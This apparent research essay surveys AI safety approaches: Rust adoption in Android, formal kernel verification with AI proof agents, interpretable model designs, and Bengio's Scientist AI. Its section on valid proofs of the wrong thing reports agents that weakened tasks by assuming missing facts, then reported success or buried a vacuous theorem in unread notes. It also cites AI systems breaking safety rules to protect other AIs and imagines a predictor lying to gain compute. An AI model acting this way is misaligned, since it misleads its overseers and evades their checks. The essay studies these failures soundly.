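*Google's Shift to Rust Programming Cuts Android Memory Vulnerabilities by 52%* reports that memory errors fell from 76 to 24 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities over six years, a drop of 52 percentage points. In 2025 the share was below 20 per cent for the first time. The security company ThreatDown explains that Google counted the critical and high-severity vulnerabilities in its Android security bulletins, along with others its own staff reported.

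The share of vulnerabilities that are memory errors can also fall because other kinds become more common. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory errors in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. Together with the shares, these counts imply that other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to perhaps 150. The number of memory errors still fell by more than three-quarters, which is a better measure of progress than the fall in their share.

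Rust accounts for only part of the decline. The share had already dropped below 70 per cent in 2022, when Google's developers were still adding far more C++ than Rust. New code in Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, probably contributed to the early decline.

Vander Stoep also compared how often memory errors occur in each language. Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, while the historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000. One vulnerability is a tiny sample, but the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval is 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines, which is still about 900 times lower than for C and C++. A more serious problem is that much of the Rust code is only a few years old, so researchers have had less time to find its faults, but age alone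 is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The one error was in "unsafe" Rust, which the compiler cannot fully check and which programmers use for tasks such as controlling hardware directly. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is unsafe. If those lines were as faulty as C++, they would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities.

Google's developers were also more productive with Rust. They rolled back medium and large changes about a quarter as often as with C++, and reviewing a change took 25 per cent less time. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size from largely the same group of developers, but the teams had chosen where to use Rust, so the tasks may have differed. If Rust did cause the gains, it is an optimistic precedent for safer AI designs, because its users gained more than safety by switching.

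### Replacing only the new code

C, C++ and assembly language make up over 70 per cent of the Android platform, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory unsafety*. Rewriting all of it would have taken years and introduced new mistakes. Google didn't need to rewrite it all, because Rust and C programs can call each other's functions and because most vulnerabilities are in recent code. A forum comment in *5 million Rust LOC* quotes Google's estimate that five-year-old Android code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Developers have usually found and fixed the worst faults in code that old.

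A simple model shows how much this helps. Suppose a project adds the same amount of code every year, and the vulnerabilities in each year's code decline at a steady rate. A 7.4-fold fall over five years is a fall of about a third every year. If all new code is free of memory errors, total vulnerabilities fall at the same rate, and 1/7.4 of them, or 14 per cent, remain after five years. Starting from 223, this would leave 30. Android's actual figure of just under 50 after five years is plausible under this model, since its developers were still writing plenty of C++.

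Partial replacement worked because each safe component removes its own share of the memory errors, just as each linear layer in Kimi K3 saves its own share of memory. AI developers cannot easily replace a neural network part by part, because training normally adjusts all the weights together and leaves no old part unchanged. They could gradually replace the ordinary software around it, such as the programs that give a model access to files and websites.

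### Proving a kernel correct

A memory-safe program can still do the wrong thing. Klein and colleagues proved a property much stronger than memory safety for seL4, a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware. seL4 is a microkernel, so it leaves jobs such as controlling devices to ordinary programs outside it.

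The researchers described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification of 4,900 lines defines what the kernel does in response to each request. An executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the version that runs. The researchers used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to prove first that the abstract specification allows everything the executable specification can do, and then that the executable specification allows everything the C code can do. For example, an abstract specification might let the kernel run any program that is ready. If the executable specification takes the first program on a list, the researchers have to prove that every program on the list is ready.

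Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts that must be true before and after every request. One invariant in seL4 is that every reference points to an object of the right type. The team proved over 150 invariants, and each had to hold for the whole kernel.

The proof implies that seL4 never crashes, never enters an infinite loop and has no buffer overflows, provided that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware are all correct. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* explains that the researchers have since extended the proof to the compiled program, to security properties and to more types of processor.

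The 2009 proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, 9 of which went into methods and tools that others could reuse. Writing the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take 6. Their proof uncovered 144 defects in the C code, after testing and early use had found 16.

Changing the kernel could also take a lot of work. A new request that combined existing ones took a day to design and build, and less than a week to verify. But another feature affected less than 5 per cent of the code and took about a year to verify, because it broke assumptions throughout the proof.

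The verified kernel was nearly as fast as a competing kernel with hand-written assembly code at sending a message from one program to another, the most important measure for a microkernel. It took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for the competitor. In 2009 the proof did not yet cover the fast version of this operation, though Klein and colleagues expected no difficulty in verifying it.

Despite this, seL4 spread slowly, mainly to products where a failure could kill someone or expose secrets. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* lists an unmanned helicopter and a car from the Chinese manufacturer NIO among its uses. NIO reported in 2024 that its SkyOS software was in over 600,000 vehicles, but some of those vehicles are models without seL4. The ONVO L60, the model with the seL4-based system, went on sale fifteen years after the original proof.

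### Proofs that spread faster

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers have proved that compiled programs behave as their source code specifies. Xavier Leroy started it at the French research institute Inria in 2005. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers with random programs. Every other compiler they tested produced wrong code for some programs, but they found no such errors in the verified parts of CompCert. CompCert is still a specialist product, used for systems such as the controls of emergency generators in nuclear power stations. Most programmers still use unverified compilers, which produce faster code. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the need to write proofs by hand.

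Verified cryptography has spread much further. Firefox adopted verified encryption code in 2017 and Chrome did so in 2018, so hundreds of millions of people have used it. Encryption routines are easier to verify because they are short, they seldom change, and published standards define exactly what they should compute. The verified versions were also about as fast as the old ones, so browser makers could switch without slowing their browsers much.

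Programs called SMT solvers can produce some kinds of proof automatically, as long as the question fits a simple logical language. Amazon's cloud storage service runs such solvers a billion times a day in its security controls, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*.

### AI cuts the cost

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant to do the same. Dozens of Claude agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded with a shared plan that recorded which theorems depended on which.

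The following month, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of mathematical symmetry. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The human proof was spread over more than 500 articles. While translating it, Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments.

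Agents have also reduced the human time needed to prove properties of software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes directing agents that wrote and verified security software. One module, which implements an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, took about six hours of human supervision. A junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable module. Both proofs covered only run-time errors, such as reading outside a list, and did not establish that the encryption was correct.

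*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how an agent proved that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. The proof took about 96 hours. A similar proof took human experts several months, but the agent could use theirs as a template.

The best comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small teaching version of Unix with 6,657 lines of code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified it with AI agents in 102 days (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026).

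| Task | People alone | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Small kernel | 11 person-years, without tools (seL4) | 102 days, two researchers (xv6) |
| Compiler stage | Several months | About 96 hours |
| FrodoKEM | About six weeks | About six hours of supervision |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Multi-year project, unfinished | 11 days |

Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent less than one person-year on the xv6 proof and its framework, even assuming they worked on nothing else. In some ways xv6 was harder to verify than seL4. It runs on several processor cores at once, which Klein and colleagues had left for later, and the new proof covers the compiled program and a detailed model of the processor. But the xv6 proof only limits which outputs are allowed, so a kernel that froze forever would satisfy it, whereas seL4's proof guarantees that every request finishes.

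The agents wrote about 1.3 million lines of the proof, around 190 for every line of the kernel. The length matters little because a computer checks the proof. The agents also needed a median of only 35 minutes to repair the proof after the researchers changed the kernel's source code.

The two researchers paid under $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus rent for several virtual machines. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) had estimated that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, based on one agent's cost of $12.60 per problem. The subscriptions were flat-rate, so their price probably understates the cost of the computing.

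If a safer AI design depends on verified software, its developers should now plan for months of proof work rather than decades.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

Even when agents can produce proofs with little effort, people still have to check what the agents have proved. One of Philipp's programs used SSH, a standard for secure connections. The standard derives each key from several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified the order. The mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, a widely used program that follows the standard.

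Agents can also weaken a task to make it easier. When Philipp's agent could not complete some proofs, it told the prover to assume the missing facts and reported success. Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned late in their project that their crash-recovery theorem was empty, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

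The checking software can fail as well. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in how Lean handled a request for one character far beyond the end of a text. Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Combining the two answers gives a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault affects only proofs that rely on Lean's compiler, and a list of a proof's assumptions shows whether it does. Anthropic's proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so this fault does not affect it.

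### What a specification for AI would need

Anthropic reports that the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem started from a single line of Lean, the only Lean people wrote for the project. Mathematicians can easily check that this line states Fermat's claim. The main theorem about xv6 depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, not counting the processor model and the program itself. Those definitions are much harder to check, but the researchers could compare their hardware definitions with real machines, and Philipp could work from published standards.

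Nobody has a comparable specification for the good behaviour of a general AI. If a user asks for help persuading an elderly parent to move into a care home, good advice depends on the parent's wishes and health, whether the user is honest, and what counts as undue pressure. No standard defines the right answer, and proposals for guaranteed safe AI would have to overcome this problem.

Developers can still specify narrower properties, such as memory safety, which a program can have whatever its purpose. The xv6 theorem includes another: an unverified program running in xv6's sandbox cannot damage the kernel or change files it has not been given access to. In principle, the same kind of guarantee could cover a program that runs an AI model. But a sandboxed program in xv6 may print anything on the screen, and much of the harm a chatbot can do comes from what it writes.

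## Language models built to be interpretable

Two recent designs change the network itself so that people can follow more of its internal work, which a proof about the surrounding software does not explain. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers let researchers trace simple behaviour step by step, but they need 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute. Steerling-8B, from the start-up Guide Labs, uses a layer that makes up about 4 per cent of the model to split each prediction into contributions from named concepts and other parts. It needs much less additional compute mainly because it leaves the rest of the network as hard to interpret as before.

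### Forcing weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a single idea involves many neurons. One likely cause is superposition, where the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping combinations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this overlap by leaving each neuron only a few connections.

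In one experiment, small transformers were trained on Python code. After every training step, all but the largest weights in each matrix were set to zero. The share of weights kept shrank over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tests that each make the model choose between two possible next tokens. For each test, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of parts that can do the task while everything else is switched off. They switched a part off by fixing its value at its average over the training text. The search gives each part a switch and adjusts all the switches to reduce both the error on the test and the number of parts in use. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token.

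The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the model depended on the circuit.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

Python accepts both `print("hello")` and `print('hello')`, but the closing quotation mark must match the opening one. One sparse model chooses the matching mark using 9 connections and 12 nodes, which are neurons or channels that carry numbers between layers.

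Early in the network, two neurons process the opening quotation mark. The first, a quote detector, is positive for both kinds of mark. The second, a quote classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention step uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query is the same for every text.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the query is 5 and the key is 1 for the opening mark and 0 for five other tokens. Without the scaling step, the opening mark scores 5 and the others 0, so softmax gives the opening mark 97 per cent of the weight. If the classifier is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the output is +0.97 after a double opening mark, which makes a double closing mark more likely, and −0.97 after a single opening mark, which makes a single closing mark more likely.

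The two neurons and the key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The explanation therefore covers what they do in this task, which may not be everything they do.

A second circuit let Gao and colleagues predict the model's mistakes. The model determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The researchers therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Such lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is more convincing than a diagram of the circuit, because a wrong explanation would be unlikely to predict a new kind of failure.

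Each of these explanations took a researcher about a day. In the circuits for more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other uses.

### What sparsity costs

When Gao and colleagues set more weights to zero in a model of fixed size, its circuits became smaller but its predictions got worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions. However, the researchers have found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable.

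Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, these units can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose units. The nonzero weights of a sparse model are scattered, so the chip must either multiply blocks that are mostly zeros or use the slower units. A chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately, so the researchers conclude that sparse models can never match ordinary ones in hardware efficiency.

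Training is also inefficient in other ways. The model starts out dense, and even after most weights are zero, the program calculates an update for every weight to decide which ones to keep. The standard training method also stores running averages for all of them. Many neurons stop responding to any input, which wastes capacity. Better methods could reduce these inefficiencies, so the range of 100 to 1,000 applies to an early version of the technique. The hardware problem would remain.

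The researchers think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They would like to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, and then look for the same circuits in ordinary models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. A sparse equivalent would currently take 100 to 1,000 times as many, or 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶, which is about as many as a large frontier training run.

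They also propose connecting sparse models to ordinary ones with bridges, which are learned translations between the two models' internal numbers at a particular layer. The researchers train the sparse model so that a calculation can start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same prediction. They can then change a readable part of the sparse model and carry the change over to the ordinary one. In one test, they set the sparse model's quote classifier as if the text had opened with a single quotation mark, and the ordinary model became much more likely to close with one. A similar test on line endings had a weaker effect.

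Gao and colleagues suggest that a bridged model could save compute by covering only a narrow subject, such as deception. A sparse model used this way would be a tool for inspecting frontier models and would not have to match them. Its value would depend on how accurately the bridges translate between the two models.

### Doubts about the circuits

A circuit is faithful if it does a task the same way the full model does. The search for circuits does not guarantee faithfulness, because it accepts any small set of parts that gives the right answers.

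Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces a supposedly irrelevant part's value with values it takes on other texts, rather than with its average. The test also swaps values that supposedly mean the same thing.

A 2026 replication gave more reason for doubt. It used sparse models trained on simple stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary model. But the search for circuits also found them for a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 per cent accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". The search had apparently assembled a mechanism the full model never used.

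Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The search for circuits used only sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit can get these right by using the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's, but only the first method works when both people have the same gender. On same-gender sentences, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, but many of the circuits gave it almost none because they used the second method.

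These results cast doubt on the search but do not show that sparse training fails. The replication also set inactive parts to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The quotation-mark circuit has better support because Gao and colleagues checked its parts by hand. The 16-fold difference in circuit size they reported is less certain because it depends on the kind of search that went wrong in the replication.

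Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed up to 100 rules for when that weight matters, such as "after a word for speaking", and a program tested each rule.

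A rule had to meet three conditions to pass. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75 per cent of the damage, restoring it everywhere else could undo no more than 25 per cent, and the rule could apply to no more than half of the text. The researchers tested the best rule for each weight on ten new samples.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule, per cent |
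|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 15.0 |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 9.6 |
| Ordinary model, simple stories | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4 |

The abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, for the 2026 ICML conference, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for ordinary ones. Those ranges match the results of an easier test, which required a rule to work on only one new sample.

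This is good evidence that sparse training makes weights more readable, and the doubts about circuits do not affect it. But most of the nonzero weights still lack a reliable rule, and a rule describes when a weight matters without fully explaining what it does.

### A layer of named concepts

Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B by starting from what it wanted people to be able to read. The model, released in February 2026, has 8 billion parameters and generates text by diffusion (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026). The company has a commercial interest in the design. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform that runs on the model. Guide Labs made all the measurements of Steerling-8B discussed here.

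The main technical account is Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from June 2026. The company built a list of 33,732 named concepts by having a language model tag 44 million passages and then grouping similar tags. A second program used this list to label the training text.

An ordinary transformer turns its final list of numbers, h, directly into a score for each possible next word. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

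h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the contributions from named concepts, and u is the same for about 101,000 further concepts that training discovers and nobody has named. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. If W_y is the model's list of weights for the word y, the score for that word is

score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose the model is completing "The dog ate my" and gives "homework" a score of 2.5. In this invented example, the named concept "school" contributes 1.2 and "pets" 0.1, while unnamed concepts contribute 0.9 and the residual 0.3. A user can see these amounts, remove the contribution from "school", and calculate the new score.

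Training rewards the model for predicting text and for detecting the labelled concepts. The objective also penalizes unnamed concepts that duplicate named ones. Training randomly removes some of the residual, so the model learns to rely more on the concepts.

### The matched comparisons

The fairest way to measure how much the concept layer reduces performance is to train the same model with and without it. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) reports this comparison at three sizes, for both standard and diffusion models. Average accuracy on five tests was nearly the same with and without the layer, and the paper calls the reduction a "fixed tax".

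The 2026 experiments compared the same four designs at several compute budgets. The budgets the company lists run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for ordinary models and from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ for concept models. The highest is about 50 times the lowest, although the company describes the range as three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, but the company did not train an ordinary model of that size on the same data for comparison.

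Guide Labs reports that adding the layer produces a small, fixed offset, but the fitted curves suggest a penalty that would shrink as compute grows. For standard models, the loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.060) without the layer and C^(−0.070) with it. Guide Labs does not give a compute penalty, so its result cannot be compared directly with the factor of 14 for masked diffusion.

The company warns that this steeper improvement is probably misleading. The list of concepts is the same for every model, so the layer makes up 89 per cent of the smallest model and hurts its performance. The company extended the steep line for diffusion models to the compute of Steerling-8B and got a predicted loss of 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72. A curve that levels off gave 2.61, which was closer but still too low.

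The layer makes up about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B and adds a similar share to the arithmetic. In a much larger model with the same list of concepts, its share would fall below 1 per cent. But Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept adds two lists of numbers as long as h, so a million of them in the same form would roughly double the size of an 8-billion-parameter model.

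The residual also helps preserve the model's abilities. Because ε is defined as whatever k and u leave out, the three parts always add up to the original h when the model is in use, and no information is lost however poorly the concepts describe the text. The 2025 design had no residual, so all information had to pass through named or unnamed concepts. Guide Labs later compared the two versions and kept the residual because removing it reduced the model's abilities too much. That result is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical scores reported in 2025, and it suggests that a complete account in terms of concepts would reduce the model's abilities more than the present partial one does.

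### Comparisons with other companies' models

Guide Labs also compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. These comparisons are weak evidence of how much the concept layer hurts performance, because the models also differ in their data, training methods and compute. The company estimates that the other developers used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven tests |
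|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The six other models average 57.8, about 6 points above Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B beats Llama 2 overall only because of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Without that test, Llama 2 would lead 54.0 to 52.9. Guide Labs added more mathematics to the last stage of training, which raised Steerling-8B's GSM8K score from 14.0 to 44.4.

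Steerling-8B is a capable small model for the compute it used. But comparing it with these models doesn't show whether the concept layer hurts performance, because diffusion and the training data could also affect the results. The concept layer could substantially reduce performance even if Steerling-8B compares well.

### Do the concepts drive the output?

A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make a model look readable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. If training rewards a model for producing the right labels, the model might learn to produce them while using other computations to make its decisions.

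The company answers that each contribution is an exact term in the score, so changing it changes the score. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the labels are informative, because any list of numbers can be split into parts that add up to it. The label "school" is informative only if the part it names carries information about schools and little else. Guide Labs uses the term "concept leakage" for the risk that a concept carries other information, such as a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender.

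Its measurements only partly answer the objection. Concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the total size of the contributions, but that includes unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one. A language model rated how well each named concept's name fits the words the concept promotes, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

The company also tested steering, which means adding a concept to the network's internal numbers to try to bring it into the text. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* shows successful examples, but the systematic results were mixed. After the main training run, steering produced the intended concept slightly more strongly than a written instruction did, scoring 1.07 out of 2 against 0.91, but text quality was much lower, at 0.97 against 1.59. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the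 company pushed them.

Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to such changes, which raised the scores to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. This made the model easier to control, but the higher scores are weaker evidence that the same concepts drive the model's output when nobody is steering it, because the company trained the response directly.

Another reason for caution is that the same steering may have different effects at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single list of numbers that steered an ordinary model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. The last step of Steerling-8B adds up contributions by design, so this cannot happen in that step. But the company's steering also changes earlier layers, where it could.

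A more direct test would remove a named concept's contribution to the model's predictions on unsteered text and check that the predictions get worse where the concept is relevant and nowhere else. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used nearly the same test on single weights.

*Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports that larger models detect the labelled concepts more accurately and separate them better from the unnamed ones. With more training text, the concepts also match their names more closely. These trends are encouraging for the concept layer, but they do not show that the transformer underneath becomes easier to understand. They also did not hold throughout the full training run. In its final third, the named and unnamed concepts began to overlap sharply, a problem that had not appeared in the small experiments. Further training reduced the overlap by 19 per cent.

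### Why the prices differ

The two designs make different parts of the network readable.

| | Weight-sparse transformers | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| What people can follow | Every step, in a few simple tasks | The last step, for every token |
| Reported cost | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | A layer with 4 per cent of the parameters, plus a small loss in prediction |
| Largest model | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 8 billion parameters |

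Suppose a model tells a customer that a faulty product is safe. With Steerling-8B, researchers could see that a concept such as "reassurance" contributed to the answer, but not whether the transformer had recognised the fault and then produced a false answer, because that would happen before the concept layer. Guide Labs says its design does not make the whole model understandable. In a sparse model, researchers could in principle trace the answer back through every connection, though nobody has done this for behaviour nearly this complex.

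Extending the low-overhead method to the whole network would require naming the concepts at every layer and explaining how each layer turns the previous layer's concepts into its own. The 4 per cent figure does not include the overhead of doing this. A buyer who only needs to know which topics influenced an answer may still find the present version useful.

Both designs also compete with better ways of interpreting ordinary models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in ordinary networks are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. They work for Goodfire, which sells interpretability research, so they have a commercial interest too. If their result holds for frontier models, it will be harder to justify a readable design that needs much more compute.

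### Distance from the frontier

OpenAI's sparse models write only simple Python and are far too weak to place on a general index of ability. They are still far short of GPT-3, so they are more than six years behind the frontier.

Steerling-8B performs about as well as Llama 2 7B, which was a small model even when Meta released it in 2023. It is therefore more than three years behind the frontier. Much of that gap comes from its small budget. Guide Labs did the main training run in 21 days on 320 chips, and all of the model's training used less than a thousandth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A richer developer could close part of the gap by training a larger version.

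Such a developer would also have to add reinforcement learning, which Guide Labs has not yet tried with this design. Rewarding a model for its results could change what a concept represents while its label stays the same. The labels would then become less accurate as the model became more capable.

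## Scientist AI and guaranteed safe AI

Scientist AI and guaranteed safe AI both aim to provide an argument that an AI will behave well, whereas sparse models and concept layers only help people see what a network is doing. Scientist AI, from the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, keeps the neural network but changes what it learns to do. It could reuse much of the current approach to building AI, but how much extra compute it would need is still unknown. Guaranteed safe AI requires a mathematical model of the world and a mathematical definition of harm, and for most uses of general AI nobody knows how to write either.

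### Claims and facts

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research on neural networks, founded LawZero in 2025. He argues that ordinary training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose. A model that learns to imitate people may pick up their drive to survive, and rewarding it for results may add other goals. Both he and *AI Safety* (2026) cite cases in which AI systems broke safety rules to protect other AIs, even though this didn't help with the user's task.

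The core of Scientist AI is a predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training text needs careful preparation because most of what people write is neither certainly true nor certainly false.

An ordinary language model trained on a pupil's sentence "The dog ate my homework" learns to produce that sentence in similar situations. The predictor's training data would instead contain the record "The pupil wrote that the dog ate the homework", with the source and date. This record is true even if the excuse is a lie. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of record a communication act, and most text would enter the data in this form. A different form, called factual syntax, marks direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements.

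The predictor also uses factual syntax for hypotheses, such as "The dog ate the homework". Suppose that dogs eat 1 per cent of all missing homework, and that pupils give this excuse 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 10 per cent when it is false. When a pupil gives the excuse, the predictor should multiply the odds of the story by nine, which raises its probability from 1 to 8 per cent. If a vet then finds paper in the dog's stomach, which is 500 times as likely if the story is true, the probability should rise to 98 per cent.

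Nobody has checked the truth of most claims in a large collection of text. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that whenever a record reports a claim, the truth of that claim must be one of the possible explanations for the record. This forces the predictor to give the claim a probability even in subjects where its training data contains no verified answers. They expect real facts to make the best explanations, because one fact can account for many reports, paraphrases and measurements, and they propose tests for this assumption.

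Verified facts come mostly from mathematics, programming and science, so the predictor has to extend factual syntax to subjects such as psychology. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, asked whether this extension might fail completely. Bengio replied that the predictor would then give probabilities far from 0 and 1. This is the safe way to fail, but a system that is unsure about anything involving people would be of little use in most jobs, and if it were used to check the actions of other AIs, it would block a great deal of harmless work.

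### The training objective

The ideal predictor would follow Bayes' theorem exactly. If D is the set of training records and P₀ is the probability of each possible world before seeing them, the right answer to "How likely is y, given x?" is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

P₀ gives higher probability to worlds with shorter descriptions, much as scientists favour simpler theories. The training objective must be zero for a predictor that gives exactly these answers and positive for any other. Bengio and colleagues call these answers honest, but the answers can still be wrong if the records are misleading or incomplete.

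Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, because there are too many possible worlds. So a second trained component, the explainer, proposes a few statements that might help explain the matter, such as "The dog was alone in the room". The predictor estimates how likely each statement is and how likely the answer is if that statement is true. The system can repeat this with several sets of statements and average the results. It can also show the statements to the user as an explanation.

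The paper leaves much of this to be built. It lists requirements for the objective and for the software that separates claims from facts, but does not give a finished algorithm for either.

### No reward for consequences

The predictor must be trained only on how well it explains a fixed set of past records. Training must not favour one version over another because of what happens after people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this requirement consequence invariance.

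The rule excludes ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers also usually save several versions of a model during training, and the rule forbids choosing the one that made the fewest errors after release, because a predictor can reduce its errors by changing the world. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a system rewarded for its future accuracy might lie to people to get more computing power, or kill everyone to make the world easier to predict. The rule lets developers add new observations to the records, but only for a later training run.

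Some forecasts affect the outcome they predict, even when the forecaster doesn't intend to influence it. If voters trust the system, predicting a win for either candidate might make that candidate win, so both forecasts could be correct. The design handles this by having the predictor estimate what would happen if each answer were released. Separate code then chooses among the answers that would still be accurate once released, using written criteria that people can audit.

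The formal definition of consequence invariance relies on symmetry. Swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss gives a future that was equally likely beforehand, so training must treat a predictor and its swapped version alike. Training therefore cannot favor a predictor for bringing about one future rather than the other.

An example in the paper shows a gap in this protection. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences its direction. A predictor that treats up and down symmetrically cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards −5. But it can steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

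### What the July 2026 proof shows

The proof concerns a predictor behind a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding program uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the harm. An answer that raised p from 0.1 to 1 per cent would raise the log-odds by 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold it.

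A predictor counts as dangerous if the whole deployment still raises the risk of that harm by more than a second limit. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

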